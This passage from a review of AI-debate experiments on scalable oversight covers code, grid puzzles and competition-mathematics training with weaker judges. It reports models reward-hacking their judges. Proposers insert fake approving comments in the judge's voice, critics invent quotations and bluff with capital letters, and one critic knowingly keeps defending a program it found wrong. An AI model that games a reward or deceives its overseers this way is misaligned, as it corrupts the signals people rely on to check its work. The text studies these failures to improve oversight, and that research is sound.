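| One argument, with no conversation | 1.23 |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |

On this scale, the judge's score with no help is 4p − 2, where p is the average probability it gives to the right answer, so the score of 1.24 corresponds to 81%. For debates in which both sides write simultaneously, the same conversion gives 85% for the shorter version and 86% for the longer one. Debate therefore added four or five percentage points to a judge that was already doing well, which is about the gain the worked model gives for a judge who can solve most of the problems. The experiment used one judge and 100 questions, and the researchers described it as small and demonstrative.

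The judge did far worse with a consultant than with no help. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think questioning the consultant made the judge easier to manipulate, because a single argument without a conversation did not cause a similar drop. But the consultants also had different instructions from the other advisers, so the conversation may not be the only cause.

Unlike the 2024 experiment, this one showed a link between more capable debaters and better results. But when a model debates a copy of itself, the measures of capability and success both depend on the same probabilities from the judge. A model whose debates leave the judge surer of the right answer tends to score higher on both, so at least part of the link comes from how the measures are calculated.

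The calculator itself may have mattered little. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the wrong answers and was told to avoid arithmetic mistakes, since debaters with calculators would be unlikely to make them. It was told to prefer conceptual errors, such as confusing "more" with "less". A calculator doesn't help a judge notice that kind of error, so the gap probably came mainly from using a weaker model as the judge. A better test of the calculator would use problems in which the two sides disagree about a long computation.

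### What it costs to prevent re-solving

The most obvious way to prevent re-solving is to use problems the judge can't solve, but the debaters must still be able to solve them. GPT-4 debaters couldn't when Khan and colleagues tried graduate-level science questions. The judge must also be able to follow the arguments, and Zhou and colleagues' results on hard problems suggest that it may not be able to.

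The experimenter also needs to know the right answers. A later version of *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that the researchers went through many datasets and found that machine-generated labels were often wrong, so they abandoned three sets of programming and mathematics problems. They could not use other sets because their models already solved nearly every problem in them. On questions with two options, wrong labels also make real gains look smaller. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a true gain of 26 points looks like 21.

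Another approach is to limit the judge's written reasoning. In Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' experiment, judges had to reply with only the symbol for their chosen option, so they could not write out a solution, but they still did well without help. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) compares judges from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with and without written reasoning, and finds that reasoning helps larger judges less because they are already more accurate without it. Limiting written reasoning may therefore have the least effect on the judges most able to solve the problem themselves.

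A judge needs to reason to assess an argument as well as to solve a problem, so taking away its reasoning may lower d along with s. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), models that reasoned first scored 84.5 on a multilingual test of judging, against 75.6 for models that did not. A debate may therefore fail because the judge had no chance to think about it.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, shows how badly a judge can do without working anything out. Wang trained small models on GSM8K to win the approval of judges that saw no reference answer and could only say yes or no. During training, the share of one model's answers that a 3-billion-parameter judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the model's accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. Such a judge can't re-solve the problem or even check a simple sum. A larger one accepted a neat solution that added 5, 8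 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

The remaining option is to take away tools. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge on purpose during training, and they also told it that nobody had a calculator, a search engine or the ability to run code. This stops the judge from settling a dispute by computing the answer, but because the rule applies to everyone, it does not by itself make the judge weaker than the debaters. Taking tools only from the judge does make it weaker, but then it cannot confirm what the debaters report from theirs. Both versions also make the experiment less like real oversight, since a person checking an AI system's calculation could normally use a calculator.

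## Code and grid puzzles with nothing hidden

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues tested debate without hiding any text from the judges, using programming problems and grid puzzles much harder than grade-school mathematics. Debate helped three of the five judges a great deal and made no measurable difference to the other two.

### The tasks and the rules

The 976 programming problems came from CodeContests+, a collection of competition problems. A program counts as correct if it passes tests that neither the debaters nor the judge can see. The 120 grid puzzles came from ARC-AGI-2. Each puzzle shows several pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

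The judge sees the whole problem and the whole proposed solution, so its weakness is a capability gap. The unseen tests serve only as the answer key, provided they require nothing the problem leaves out. If they require more, they in effect hide part of the question from everybody. Tests in BigCodeBench, another set of programming problems, often did this. One problem asked for a series of dates that included both ends of a range, so 1 to 10 January should have given ten entries, but the test required nine. A review that relied mainly on language models flagged faults in 646 of the set's 1,140 problems.

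In each debate, a *proposer* writes a solution, and a *critic*, played by the same model, reads it and says whether it agrees. Opponents in most earlier experiments could not choose whether to agree. The proposer and critic then make two speeches each, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. The baseline is open consultancy, which uses the same solution but has no critic. Elasky and colleagues also ran two shorter versions, in which the judge saw either the solution alone or the solution and the critic's first message.

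### How they scored the judges

Most of the proposed solutions were correct, so a judge who accepted everything would look fairly accurate. Elasky and colleagues therefore used *macro-F1*, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising wrong ones. The F1 score for each kind of solution is:

F1 = 2 × hits ÷ (2 × hits + mistakes)

For each kind of solution, hits are the solutions of that kind that the judge labels correctly. Mistakes are the judge's wrong verdicts on both kinds. Macro-F1 is the average of the two kinds' F1 scores.

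Of every 1,000 proposed programs that one judge, Qwen3.5-35B, evaluated, about 737 were correct and 263 were wrong. With a consultant, it accepted 702 of the correct programs and rejected 103 of the wrong ones, making 195 mistakes. Its F1 scores were 0.88 for correct programs and 0.51 for wrong ones, which average to a macro-F1 of 0.70. After debates, it accepted 703 of the correct programs and rejected 176 of the wrong ones, and its macro-F1 was 0.83. A judge that accepted everything would be 73.7% accurate but have a macro-F1 of 0.42.

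A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that macro-F1 favours a judge who accepts and rejects more evenly, even if the judge is guessing. In the comments on *When does debate help a weak judge?*, its later account of the work, the team replied that two judges who guessed at random, but accepted programs as often as Qwen3.5-35B did in each format, would differ by only about one point of macro-F1. Plain accuracy also rose by 7.6 to 10.9 percentage points for the three judges that gained. These judges therefore did improve, though macro-F1 makes their gains look larger.

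### Which judges gained

Solve rates in the table are the share of problems each model solved alone. Gains are in macro-F1 points, on a 100-point scale.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Debaters' solve rate | Judge's solve rate | Gain over open consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 (not significant) |
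| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Grids | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Grids | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |

The two null results don't rule out a small benefit. Elasky and colleagues calculate that they could have missed gains as large as three to five points.

Where debate helped, it mainly made judges less likely to accept wrong solutions. Wrong acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points as a share of all verdicts, while wrong rejections changed by less than three points. Reducing wrong acceptances is the more useful improvement if developers want to train on the verdicts.

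The extra text in a debate does not seem to explain the gain. In a preliminary test on the programming problems, the researchers added a second consultant, who wrote and defended a separate solution. This made no significant difference to Qwen3.5-35B and lowered Qwen3-4B's macro-F1 by 5.6 points.

### A critic with a usable advantage

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when the critic gives the judge a *usable advantage*. This means that the critic is better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution, and that the judge checks the critic's opinion instead of just summarising it.

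The pairings that gained differed from the two that didn't in how the critic compared with the judge. It isn't enough for the critic to be better at checking solutions than at writing them, because all the debating models were, including those in the two pairings that gained nothing. The critics' scores below are calculated from the error counts that Elasky and colleagues report.

| Debaters and judge | Judge, solution only | Critic | Judge, after debate |
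|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

In the first three rows, the critic was 12 to 20 points better than the judge, and the judge ended up about as good as the critic. In the last two rows, copying the critic would not have improved the judge's results. Elasky and colleagues treat the gpt-oss critic and judge as about equal, although the critic is six points behind the judge in these counts.

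The first part of the condition fits all five pairings well. But there are only five, and the researchers found the pattern after seeing the results. They describe it as a hypothesis.

### Judges who check and judges who summarise

To test the second part, the researchers had Claude Opus read a sample of the judges' explanations and fill in a questionnaire about each one. A judge counted as verifying if it did work of its own, such as tracing the program on an input or building a counterexample.

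After full debates, the three judges that gained had verified in 91% to 100% of their correct verdicts, and they did so nearly as often with a consultant. The other two verified less often with a critic. The rate for gpt-oss-20B was 82% with a consultant, 31% after a debate and 16% when it saw only the critic's first message. For Qwen3-4B, the rates were 67%, 53% and 25%.

The differences are large, but they don't show that checking caused the gains. Both parts of the condition held in the same three pairings and failed in the same two, so the experiment cannot separate them. When gpt-oss-20B stopped verifying, its macro-F1 did not fall. The rates also cover only correct verdicts, and no person checked Claude's labels.

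Later figures from the same team make the second part look weaker still. *When does debate help a weak judge?* compares how well judges did when the critic was right and when it was wrong. Qwen3.5-35B, which verified almost every time, had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. For gpt-oss-20B, the figures were 0.903 and 0.564. Critics are more often wrong on hard problems, so difficulty explains part of each drop. But Qwen, which supposedly checked the critic's claims, was misled at least as badly as gpt-oss, which supposedly repeated them. The researchers now say judges are probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time, despite instructions to check for themselves.

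One published transcript shows an example of real checking. The task is about trees, in which every point except the root hangs from another point. A point's subtree size is the number of points in the group made up of the point itself and all the points below it. Given two numbers, *n* and *s*, the program must build a tree of *n* points whose subtree sizes add up to *s*, or print "No" if no such tree exists.

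Three points can form only two tree shapes. A chain has subtree sizes of 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 6. A root with two points hanging from it has sizes of 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5. A total of 3 is therefore impossible, and for *n* points the smallest possible total is 2*n* − 1. But the submitted program rejected a total *s* only if it was smaller than *n* or larger than *n*(*n* + 1)/2. Given *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, it printed "Yes" and a tree with a total of 5.

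The critic agreed with this wrong program after trying five inputs, including *n* = 2 and *s* = 2, which it mistakenly treated as possible. In its next speech, in reasoning it probably should have kept private, it worked out the true minimum, found that the program would fail on that input, cited an instruction not to change its position, and decided to keep defending the program. The judge then traced the program on *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, which neither debater had tried, found the false "Yes" and overruled them both.

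Elasky and colleagues present this as a case of the judge checking an argument the critic supplied. The judge may well have got the idea from the critic's stray reasoning, since the proposer's reply also addresses it. But the critic's official verdict was wrong, and a judge who trusted it would have accepted the program. Their grid-puzzle example is similar. The critic considered a good objection, dropped it and agreed with a wrong answer, but the judge took up the objection and rejected the answer.

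Their example of a judge failing to check is also less clear than their summary suggests. The program had to calculate how many points to block to seal off a circle of a given radius on a grid. For a radius of 4 it printed 16, but the right answer is 20. The gpt-oss critic disagreed with the program, but its first message gave no reasons, and in its speeches it attacked a formula that the program didn't use. In their summary, they blame the judge for ignoring the critic's counterexample, a radius of 0, but the program handles that case correctly. The judge therefore had no valid objection to check. It did trace the program on several radii, but for a radius of 10 it took the expected answer from the program's own formula.

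### Solve rates do not predict the split

Under the simplest account of re-solving, debate should help judges less the more problems they can solve alone. The grid puzzles fit this account, because both judges solved few of them alone and gained a lot from debate. The programming problems do not fit, because Qwen3.5-35B solved the largest share of any judge, 65.2%, and gained 14 points, while Qwen3-4B solved 52.0% and gained nothing.

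The difference between the debaters' and judge's solve rates is no better at predicting which pairings gain. It was 8.5 percentage points for the Qwen pairing that gained and 13.2 for the one that didn't.

One reason is that solving a problem and grading a solution are different skills. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight, but without help it labelled 76% of the proposed answers correctly, compared with about 63% if it had accepted them all. It could test an answer against the example grids even when it could not have found that answer itself. A judge's unaided grading accuracy is therefore a better guide than its solving rate to how much debate can help.

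Re-solving does explain what happened when the researchers changed the judge but kept the same debates. They replaced Qwen3.5-35B with the larger Qwen3.5-122B, which had played the debaters. They also tried simpler instructions that didn't tell the judge to distrust the proposer's defence or to trace an example for itself.

| Judge and instructions | Consultancy | Debate | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
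| Qwen3.5-35B, original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 (not significant) |

Scores with debate were almost the same every time, and the gain from debate shrank because the larger judge scored higher without a critic than the smaller one did. One would expect this if the larger judge could already grade most of the programs that the critic helped the smaller one grade.

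The second row also means that about half of the original gain came from instructions that made the smaller judge worse at consultancy. Elasky and colleagues regard 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate. But the effect of instructions varies between models. Simpler instructions lowered gpt-oss-20B's scores in every format, partly because the model more often gave its verdict in a form the software couldn't read. The researchers did not repeat the grid puzzles with simpler instructions, so those gains may be inflated too.

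The choice of baseline matters even more in the competition mathematics that the team added in June. The judge gpt-oss-20B scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, 0.746 after debates and 0.682 with a consultant, so debate beat the consultant only because the consultant lowered the judge's score. On the programming problems and puzzles, by contrast, the three judges that did better with debate than with a consultant also did much better than with the solution alone.

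### Most of the gain came from the first message

The three judges that improved did about as well after the critic's first message as after a full debate. Qwen3.5-35B scored 0.846 after the first message and 0.833 after the full debate. Across the three pairings, the judge reached the same verdict in both formats on 94% to 99% of problems. Stopping after the first message also roughly halved the cost of each grid puzzle with the Opus models, from $1.55 to $0.76.

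This makes the method look more like getting a second opinion than like debate as its inventors imagined it, with two sides exposing each other's errors. The researcher who questioned macro-F1 made the same criticism, calling the method a "scaffolded grader" and arguing that oversight research should test debaters who are trying to win. The team agreed that the critic in its method was not adversarial.

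A critic's second opinion is useful only if the critic is honest. These critics mostly erred by missing faults. They objected to correct answers in less than 2% of cases on grid puzzles, but in 3.0% to 10.7% on code. Elasky and colleagues think a false account of what a program does is easier to make convincing because the judge cannot run the program. A deceptive critic could exploit this far more often. The judge and critic came from the same model family in every pairing, so they may have shared blind spots that a critic from another family would not have.

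### A critic who has to attack

Later in 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested a more adversarial version, in which the critic had to argue that the solution was wrong and could not concede. The group also used a judge weaker than the debaters, with Qwen3.6-35B judging Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main experiment.

The group wanted to know whether a model rewarded for winning debates would produce more correct solutions, so it measured the accuracy of the proposer and not the judge. It did this without training anything. For each question, Sonnet wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and, in some versions, 20 rebuttals to each critique. The judge answered "yes" or "no" to whether each solution was correct, and the probability it gave to "yes" became the score. The researchers then calculated which solutions would come out on top if the proposer picked the best of several.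 A stronger critic would likewise pick the critique that lowered the score most:

winning solution = the solution whose lowest score, over all its critiques, is highest

This formula describes the limiting case in which each side chooses from unlimited samples, but in practice each side chose from 10 or 20. The 28 questions covered programming, an earlier and easier set of ARC grid puzzles, and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematics.

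With no critic, selecting the programs the judge rated highest lowered the chance of getting a correct one. Adding a critic removed this effect and generally raised accuracy. Letting the proposer reply raised accuracy further on programs and puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs. On the proofs, the proposer did better if it simply had more room to think before answering.

The benefit from rebuttals differs from what Elasky and colleagues found, likely because Arcadia's critic had to attack correct solutions as well as wrong ones. This gave the proposer more false criticisms to answer than a critic that is free to agree would make.

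Choosing the most damaging critique, however, was not significantly better than using an ordinary one. A follow-up in the comments suggests that having many critiques helped mostly because the researchers could average the judge's scores over them. The theory of debate predicts that stronger opponents make winning answers more accurate. Arcadia Alignment cautions that the questions may have been too easy, or the selection too weak, for this effect to show.

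One of the group's examples also suggests that selecting for critiques that lower the judge's score would favour a confident false counterexample as much as a true one. A program used a formula for the average number of random steps needed to visit every point on a star-shaped network. For a centre with two neighbours, the formula gives 6. The true value is 5, because reaching the first neighbour takes one step and reaching the other takes four more on average. One critic also calculated 6 and failed to refute the program, and the judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. Another critic calculated 4 and called this a decisive counterexample, and the judge's estimate fell to almost zero. The second critic was right that the formula fails, but its own arithmetic was wrong, and the judge, which had to reply with a single word, accepted the counterexample anyway.

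A model trained on thousands of debates could also learn tricks that work on the judge across many questions. Neither experiment trained its models, so neither could detect such tricks.

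## Training on competition mathematics under a weaker judge

In an experiment published in August 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained their debaters on competition mathematics, using a weaker model's verdicts as the reward. They found that the judge stayed accurate for much longer when a critic took part. In one test, they also restricted the judge's reasoning so that it could not easily solve the problems alone.

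### How the training worked

*Reward hacking* happens when a model in training learns to exploit mistakes in the reward instead of getting better at the task. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) gives an example with grade-school problems. Training against a judge without an answer key raised the share of solutions the judge accepted from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%.

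Kenton and colleagues used problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on half of the problems and measured its progress on the other half. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The researchers used the true answers only to measure results, except in one comparison run.

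The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems itself. The trained model started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so the judge became the weaker of the two only during training. The gap stayed fairly small. At its best, the model trained with a critic solved 74.7% of the problems, eight percentage points more than the judge. The judge saw the full problem and written solution, but not the model's private reasoning.

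In the baseline, a proposer writes a solution and the judge decides whether its final answer is correct. In the main debate version, a critic reads the solution and writes a short critique before the judge decides. A longer version lets the proposer reply to the critique. The judge votes eight times on each solution, and the proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favour. If six of the eight votes accept the solution, the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

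One model plays both proposer and critic, and learns from both roles. Unlike the debaters in earlier training experiments on hidden stories, the proposer never has to defend an assigned answer. Kenton and colleagues explain in a blog post that developers would keep only the proposer's first solution after training. The team therefore cares mainly about whether that solution is correct, and much less about how the critic behaves.

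Under its standard instructions, the critic was supposed to confirm correct solutions, but its reward was higher whenever the judge rejected one. Like the critics of Elasky and colleagues, it was free to agree, and early in training it often did, but training led it to attack nearly every solution. Critics instructed to argue against every solution ended up behaving the same way.

### Small gains at the peak, larger ones afterwards

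| What earned the reward | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's approval of the solution alone | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| The judge's approval after a critique | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| A correct final answer | 77.3% | 75.9% |

The last row is the run that used the true answers, and it serves as the upper baseline. The performance gap recovered is:

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 ≈ 0.45

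Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap, but the gap was less than five points. If the true peak with debate were 73.7%, the lower end of its interval, debate would have closed only 23% of the gap. The upper baseline also comes from a single training run. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was higher than the lower baseline's, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

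The researchers consider the peak less important than what happened after it. Without a critic, the proposer's accuracy rose, peaked and then fell, while the judge's approval kept rising. With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak. This matters because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked, or therefore when to stop training. The table reports each run at its most accurate point, which the researchers could find only by using the true answers, so it makes the baseline look better than it would in practice.

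To track how well the judge was doing, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge whose verdicts have no relation to the truth:

MCC = (a × d − b × c) ÷ √((a + b)(a + c)(d + b)(d + c))

Here a is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, b the wrong ones it accepts, c the correct ones it rejects and d the wrong ones it rejects.

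An invented example shows what reward hacking does to this number. Suppose 70 of every 100 solutions are correct, and the judge at first accepts 63 of the correct ones and 12 of the 30 wrong ones. The proposer then learns to sound more convincing, and the judge accepts 69 of the correct solutions and 27 of the wrong ones. The average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.96 and the MCC falls from 0.53 to 0.20, although the solutions are no better.

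In the real experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

### How the proposer fooled the judge

Without a critic, the proposer learned to add comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic who approved of the solution. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. It also wrote with great authority, skipped steps and sometimes declared that the problem was flawed.

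In one problem, a boss adds nine letters to the top of a secretary's pile, one at a time during the day, and the secretary always types the top letter. The secretary has typed the eighth letter by lunchtime, and the question is how many typing orders are possible after lunch. The proposer assumed that the ninth letter was still to come and that the secretary would type it first, and answered 128. But the secretary may already have typed the ninth letter, or may type some of the others before it arrives. If *k* of the first seven letters are left, there are *k* + 2 possible orders, and summing over every possible set of leftover letters gives 704.

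The proposer padded this solution with remarks that the critic could find no flaws and that the judge would follow it easily, although no critic was taking part. The judge went through the argument step by step, made the same mistake and accepted the solution.

The judge's written replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 during this training, and its checks became more superficial, but in debates it kept working through the solution and the critique. Debate may have done better because an objection gives the judge a reason to keep checking. Kenton and colleagues say they don't yet understand in detail why the judge held up.

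They also found that tricks for fooling the judge carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. The model did much better on the problems it had trained on than on new ones when the reward was based on the true answers, but the difference in reward was much smaller when the judge gave it. Their explanation is that a judge makes the same kinds of mistake on many problems, while solving a problem takes skills that are more specific to it.

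Two simpler remedies failed. Asking the judge to choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking than the baseline. Making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and the judge's accuracy still declined. In preliminary runs, a critic that did not train alongside the proposer was no better than no critic. By contrast, Arcadia Alignment found that an ordinary critic worked about as well as one selected for damaging critiques. Picking the best of a few samples gives the proposer far less opportunity to adapt to a fixed critic than a long training run does.

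### Taking away the judge's reasoning

A judge that can solve two-thirds of the problems itself can often do so instead of relying on the debate. Kenton and colleagues expected a judge that couldn't do this to depend more on the arguments and gain more from extra rounds. To test this, they switched off the judge's private reasoning and told it to keep its visible reply under fifty words.

| | Standard judge | Weakened judge |
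|---|---|---|
| No critic | The proposer learns to fool the judge | The proposer learns to fool the judge faster |
| Critic | The judge holds up well | The judge holds up better than with no critic, but much less well than the standard judge |
| Critic and rebuttal | No better than a critic alone | Better than a critic alone |

Training under the weakened judge with a rebuttal produced a proposer almost as accurate as the one trained under the standard judge with a critic. The weakened judge's MCC started lower but declined at about the same rate as the standard judge's. The researchers suggest that the rate of decline may matter more for the proposer's accuracy than the starting MCC.

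The result fits the idea that re-solving leaves debate with less to add. It also shows that rebuttals can be useful in training even if they do little without training. Elasky and colleagues had found that speeches after the critic's first message hardly changed their judges' verdicts, but in *When does debate help a weak judge?* they declined to conclude that rebuttals would be useless in training.

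These results warrant caution because the statistical comparison of peaks covers only the standard judge, and the finding that rebuttals did not help that judge comes from preliminary experiments. The researchers measured how many problems the standard judge could solve but give no figure for the weakened one, so the size of the drop in skill is unknown. The rebuttal also gives the proposer the last word, which may help it even if the extra round contains no useful reasoning.

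The debates themselves raise a further doubt, because the critic mostly bluffed when facing a weakened judge. It made up quotations from the solution, claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and used bold type and capital letters for emphasis. Nearly all its valid criticisms were of copying mistakes. The judge was easily swayed. In the version with a rebuttal, the proposer responded with capital letters and accusations of its own, though the judge then paid more attention to the mathematics.

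The rebuttal may therefore have helped mainly by undoing the damage done by the critic, rather than by helping the judge with a problem it can't solve. A judge needs no mathematical ability to spot an invented quotation, because it can check the quotation against the solution. The software that Khan and colleagues used to verify quotes from stories could have done this automatically.

The standard judge was better protected from dishonest critics because it could re-solve problems itself. In one debate, the proposer had correctly solved a problem about logarithms, but the critic claimed that the solution contradicted itself on a special case. The judge worked through the special case, recalculated both answers and rejected the criticism. However, re-solving makes it harder to measure what debate adds.

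Kenton and colleagues give one example of a rebuttal helping the weakened judge, but the example is not very convincing. The proposer had correctly solved a pair of equations. The critic named no error and only urged the judge to look closely at a passage of calculus that the answer did not depend on. The proposer replied that the calculus was standard and correct. The judge accepted the solution in four sentences that restated the numbers and dismissed the critique. They did not mention the rebuttal, so the judge might have reached the same verdict without it.

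### Less ability or less time to think?

The weakened judge faces a capability gap even though it is the same model as the standard judge and knows the same mathematics, much like a mathematician who has only ten seconds to read each page.

Limiting a judge's reasoning could make debate look more useful than it would be if the judge were truly less skilled than the debaters. Debate is especially well suited to a judge who is short of time. Such a judge may be able to check any one line of a solution but not all of them, and a critic can say which line to check. Someone who never learned algebra may not be able to check the line even after the critic points it out. In DeepMind's 2024 experiments with logic puzzles, the honest debater often identified the flaw and the judge still chose the wrong answer.

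The limit could also make debate look less useful. A judge with fewer than fifty words has little room to check even one calculation in an argument, and the success of the critic's bluffs suggests that this affected the judge's decisions.

Limiting the judge's reasoning has one advantage over using a smaller model, because it is closer to the original theory of debate, where the judge can compute only a limited number of steps. But the theory also assumes that the judge can reliably check a single step, and the weakened judge often could not.

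To separate the two kinds of weakness, an experiment could compare the weakened judge with a smaller model that can reason at length but solves the same share of problems. If rebuttals helped only the judge with restricted reasoning, the result would reflect that judge's limited thinking time. If they helped both equally, the result would be better evidence about capability gaps in general.

### Judging only the final answer

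The judge had to decide whether the proposer's final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was. Kenton and colleagues point out that this can force the judge to solve the problem itself. A proposer can make a mistake and still reach the right answer, for example if the faulty step doesn't affect the result. When a critic exposes a mistake, the judge therefore can't be sure that the answer is wrong and may have to derive the correct answer independently, which is much harder than recognising one bad step. The researchers think this removes some of the advantage that debate should have in theory.

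One published transcript shows the difficulty, although it comes from a run without a critic. The problem is to find the smallest whole number for which the number itself and its square root, cube root and so on up to its eighth root, each rounded down, are all different. The researchers had told the proposer to give a wrong answer. It tried five cases, found that its method failed in all of them, and then gave 1,024 anyway.

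The judge noticed that this answer did not follow from the working, but 1,024 could still have been right. It tested the number, miscalculated the eighth root and at one point wrote that 1,024 was the known answer to the problem. It found that the answer was wrong only after redoing the calculation, which showed that the seventh and eighth roots both round down to 2.

In another case, a critic had already given the judge enough information to reject a wrong answer. Two sums of fractions add up to 8, and the task is to find the smallest possible value of their product. The proposer showed that one of the sums could not be less than about 3.62, assumed that it could equal that bound, and got a product of about 15.86. The critic correctly objected that the sum could never be that small, and the product can be as low as 15.86 only if one of the sums is as low as 3.62.

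The judge agreed with the objection but kept trying to solve the problem, using one method after another. It worked out the condition that leads to the true minimum, about 15.97, but set it aside as a special case. It failed to solve the problem, but the debate led it to correctly reject the solution for the reason the critic had given.

This difficulty is smaller for programming problems. A program is wrong if it fails on a single valid input, so a judge who confirms a critic's counterexample can reject the program without knowing how to write a correct one. This may be one reason a critic helped some of Elasky and colleagues' judges so much. For mathematics, an experimenter could instead ask the judge whether the reasoning is sound, but would then need a reliable way to grade reasoning, which an answer key doesn't provide.

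In another test, Kenton and colleagues trained a critic using the true answers, with the proposer's model held fixed. The critic learned reasonably well when rewarded for saying whether a solution was correct, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was too erratic to learn from or too hard to sway. A judge that relies on its own solution over the critic's argument would be hard to sway, but they did not test whether this was the cause.

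### Critics who exploit the judge

Debate worked in these experiments only because the researchers set a word limit for the critic. In preliminary runs without the limit, the critiques became much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. Kenton and colleagues report in their blog post that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. This is understandable, since a judge that rejects nearly everything rewards correct solutions little more than wrong ones.

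The researchers tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and reduced the reward of a critic that exceeded them. All three limits kept the training stable, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated. The researchers think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless something prevents it. However, 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error. A judge of final answers may also need a full derivation of the correct answer, which usually takes more than 150 words.

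Kenton and colleagues attribute the critic's strength partly to its going second. The critic can tailor its attack to the solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that will survive any attack. They regard this as partly intentional and compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who defends a client whether or not the client is guilty. But they had hoped the critic would argue better than it did, since it resorted to writing in capital letters and demanding that the judge rule against the proposer.

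Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at around the same time, and their critics also learned to exploit the judge. They used an older, easier set of competition problems, most of which their model could already solve, and limited its reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. Kenton and colleagues think Wells and colleagues set this limit to leave the model room to improve. The same model played the proposer and the critic, so the limit made both worse and narrowed their advantage over the judge, which is the opposite of what weakening the judge does.

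Critics with little room to reason can also undermine their own case. Arcadia Alignment switched off its debaters' private reasoning to save money, and the critics often claimed several flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one. The group thinks the withdrawn claims had already made judges suspicious.

Wells and colleagues found that, with a weak judge, debate produced more accurate proposers than training without a critic, but less accurate ones than training on the true answers. When the judge was the same model as the debaters, it graded solutions almost perfectly at the start, and the methods gave similar results. These findings come from one training run of each kind.

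Under the weak judge, the critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In the longer debates, it sometimes agreed with the proposer at first and then attacked the solution in its final speech, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge's accuracy fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions.

Kenton and colleagues emphasise that their problems were harder and left the model more to learn. But their experiment also limited critics to far fewer words, and when they removed the limit, the critics came to dominate there too. The word limit may explain the difference between the two experiments as much as the difficulty of the problems does. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, cites both experiments and calls preventing exploitation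 of the judge an open challenge.

In Wells and colleagues' experiment, the proposer kept improving even as the judge got worse. Kenton and colleagues saw something similar when they instructed both debaters to mislead a weakened judge. The critic invented arithmetic errors throughout training, and the judge accepted many of them, but the proposer soon stopped following its instructions and became about as accurate as usual.

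A less accurate judge can provide a better training signal because training depends on the difference between the rewards for correct and wrong solutions. Suppose 70% of solutions are correct. A judge that accepts 30% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones is right only 48% of the time, but it is three times as likely to reward a correct solution as a wrong one. A judge that accepts 95% of both kinds is right 68% of the time but gives the proposer no incentive to be correct.

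## Non-experts judging unfamiliar scientific claims

In the experiments on code and mathematics, the judge had the information it needed to find the answer but lacked the skill. A judge can also be weak because it never learned the relevant facts. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this knowledge gap with 507 human judgments and a range of model judges. Debate helped the people, while the results for models were mixed. Both groups judged the same questions, but the models already knew most of the answers, so their knowledge gap differed from the people's.

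### Facts that only the debaters remember

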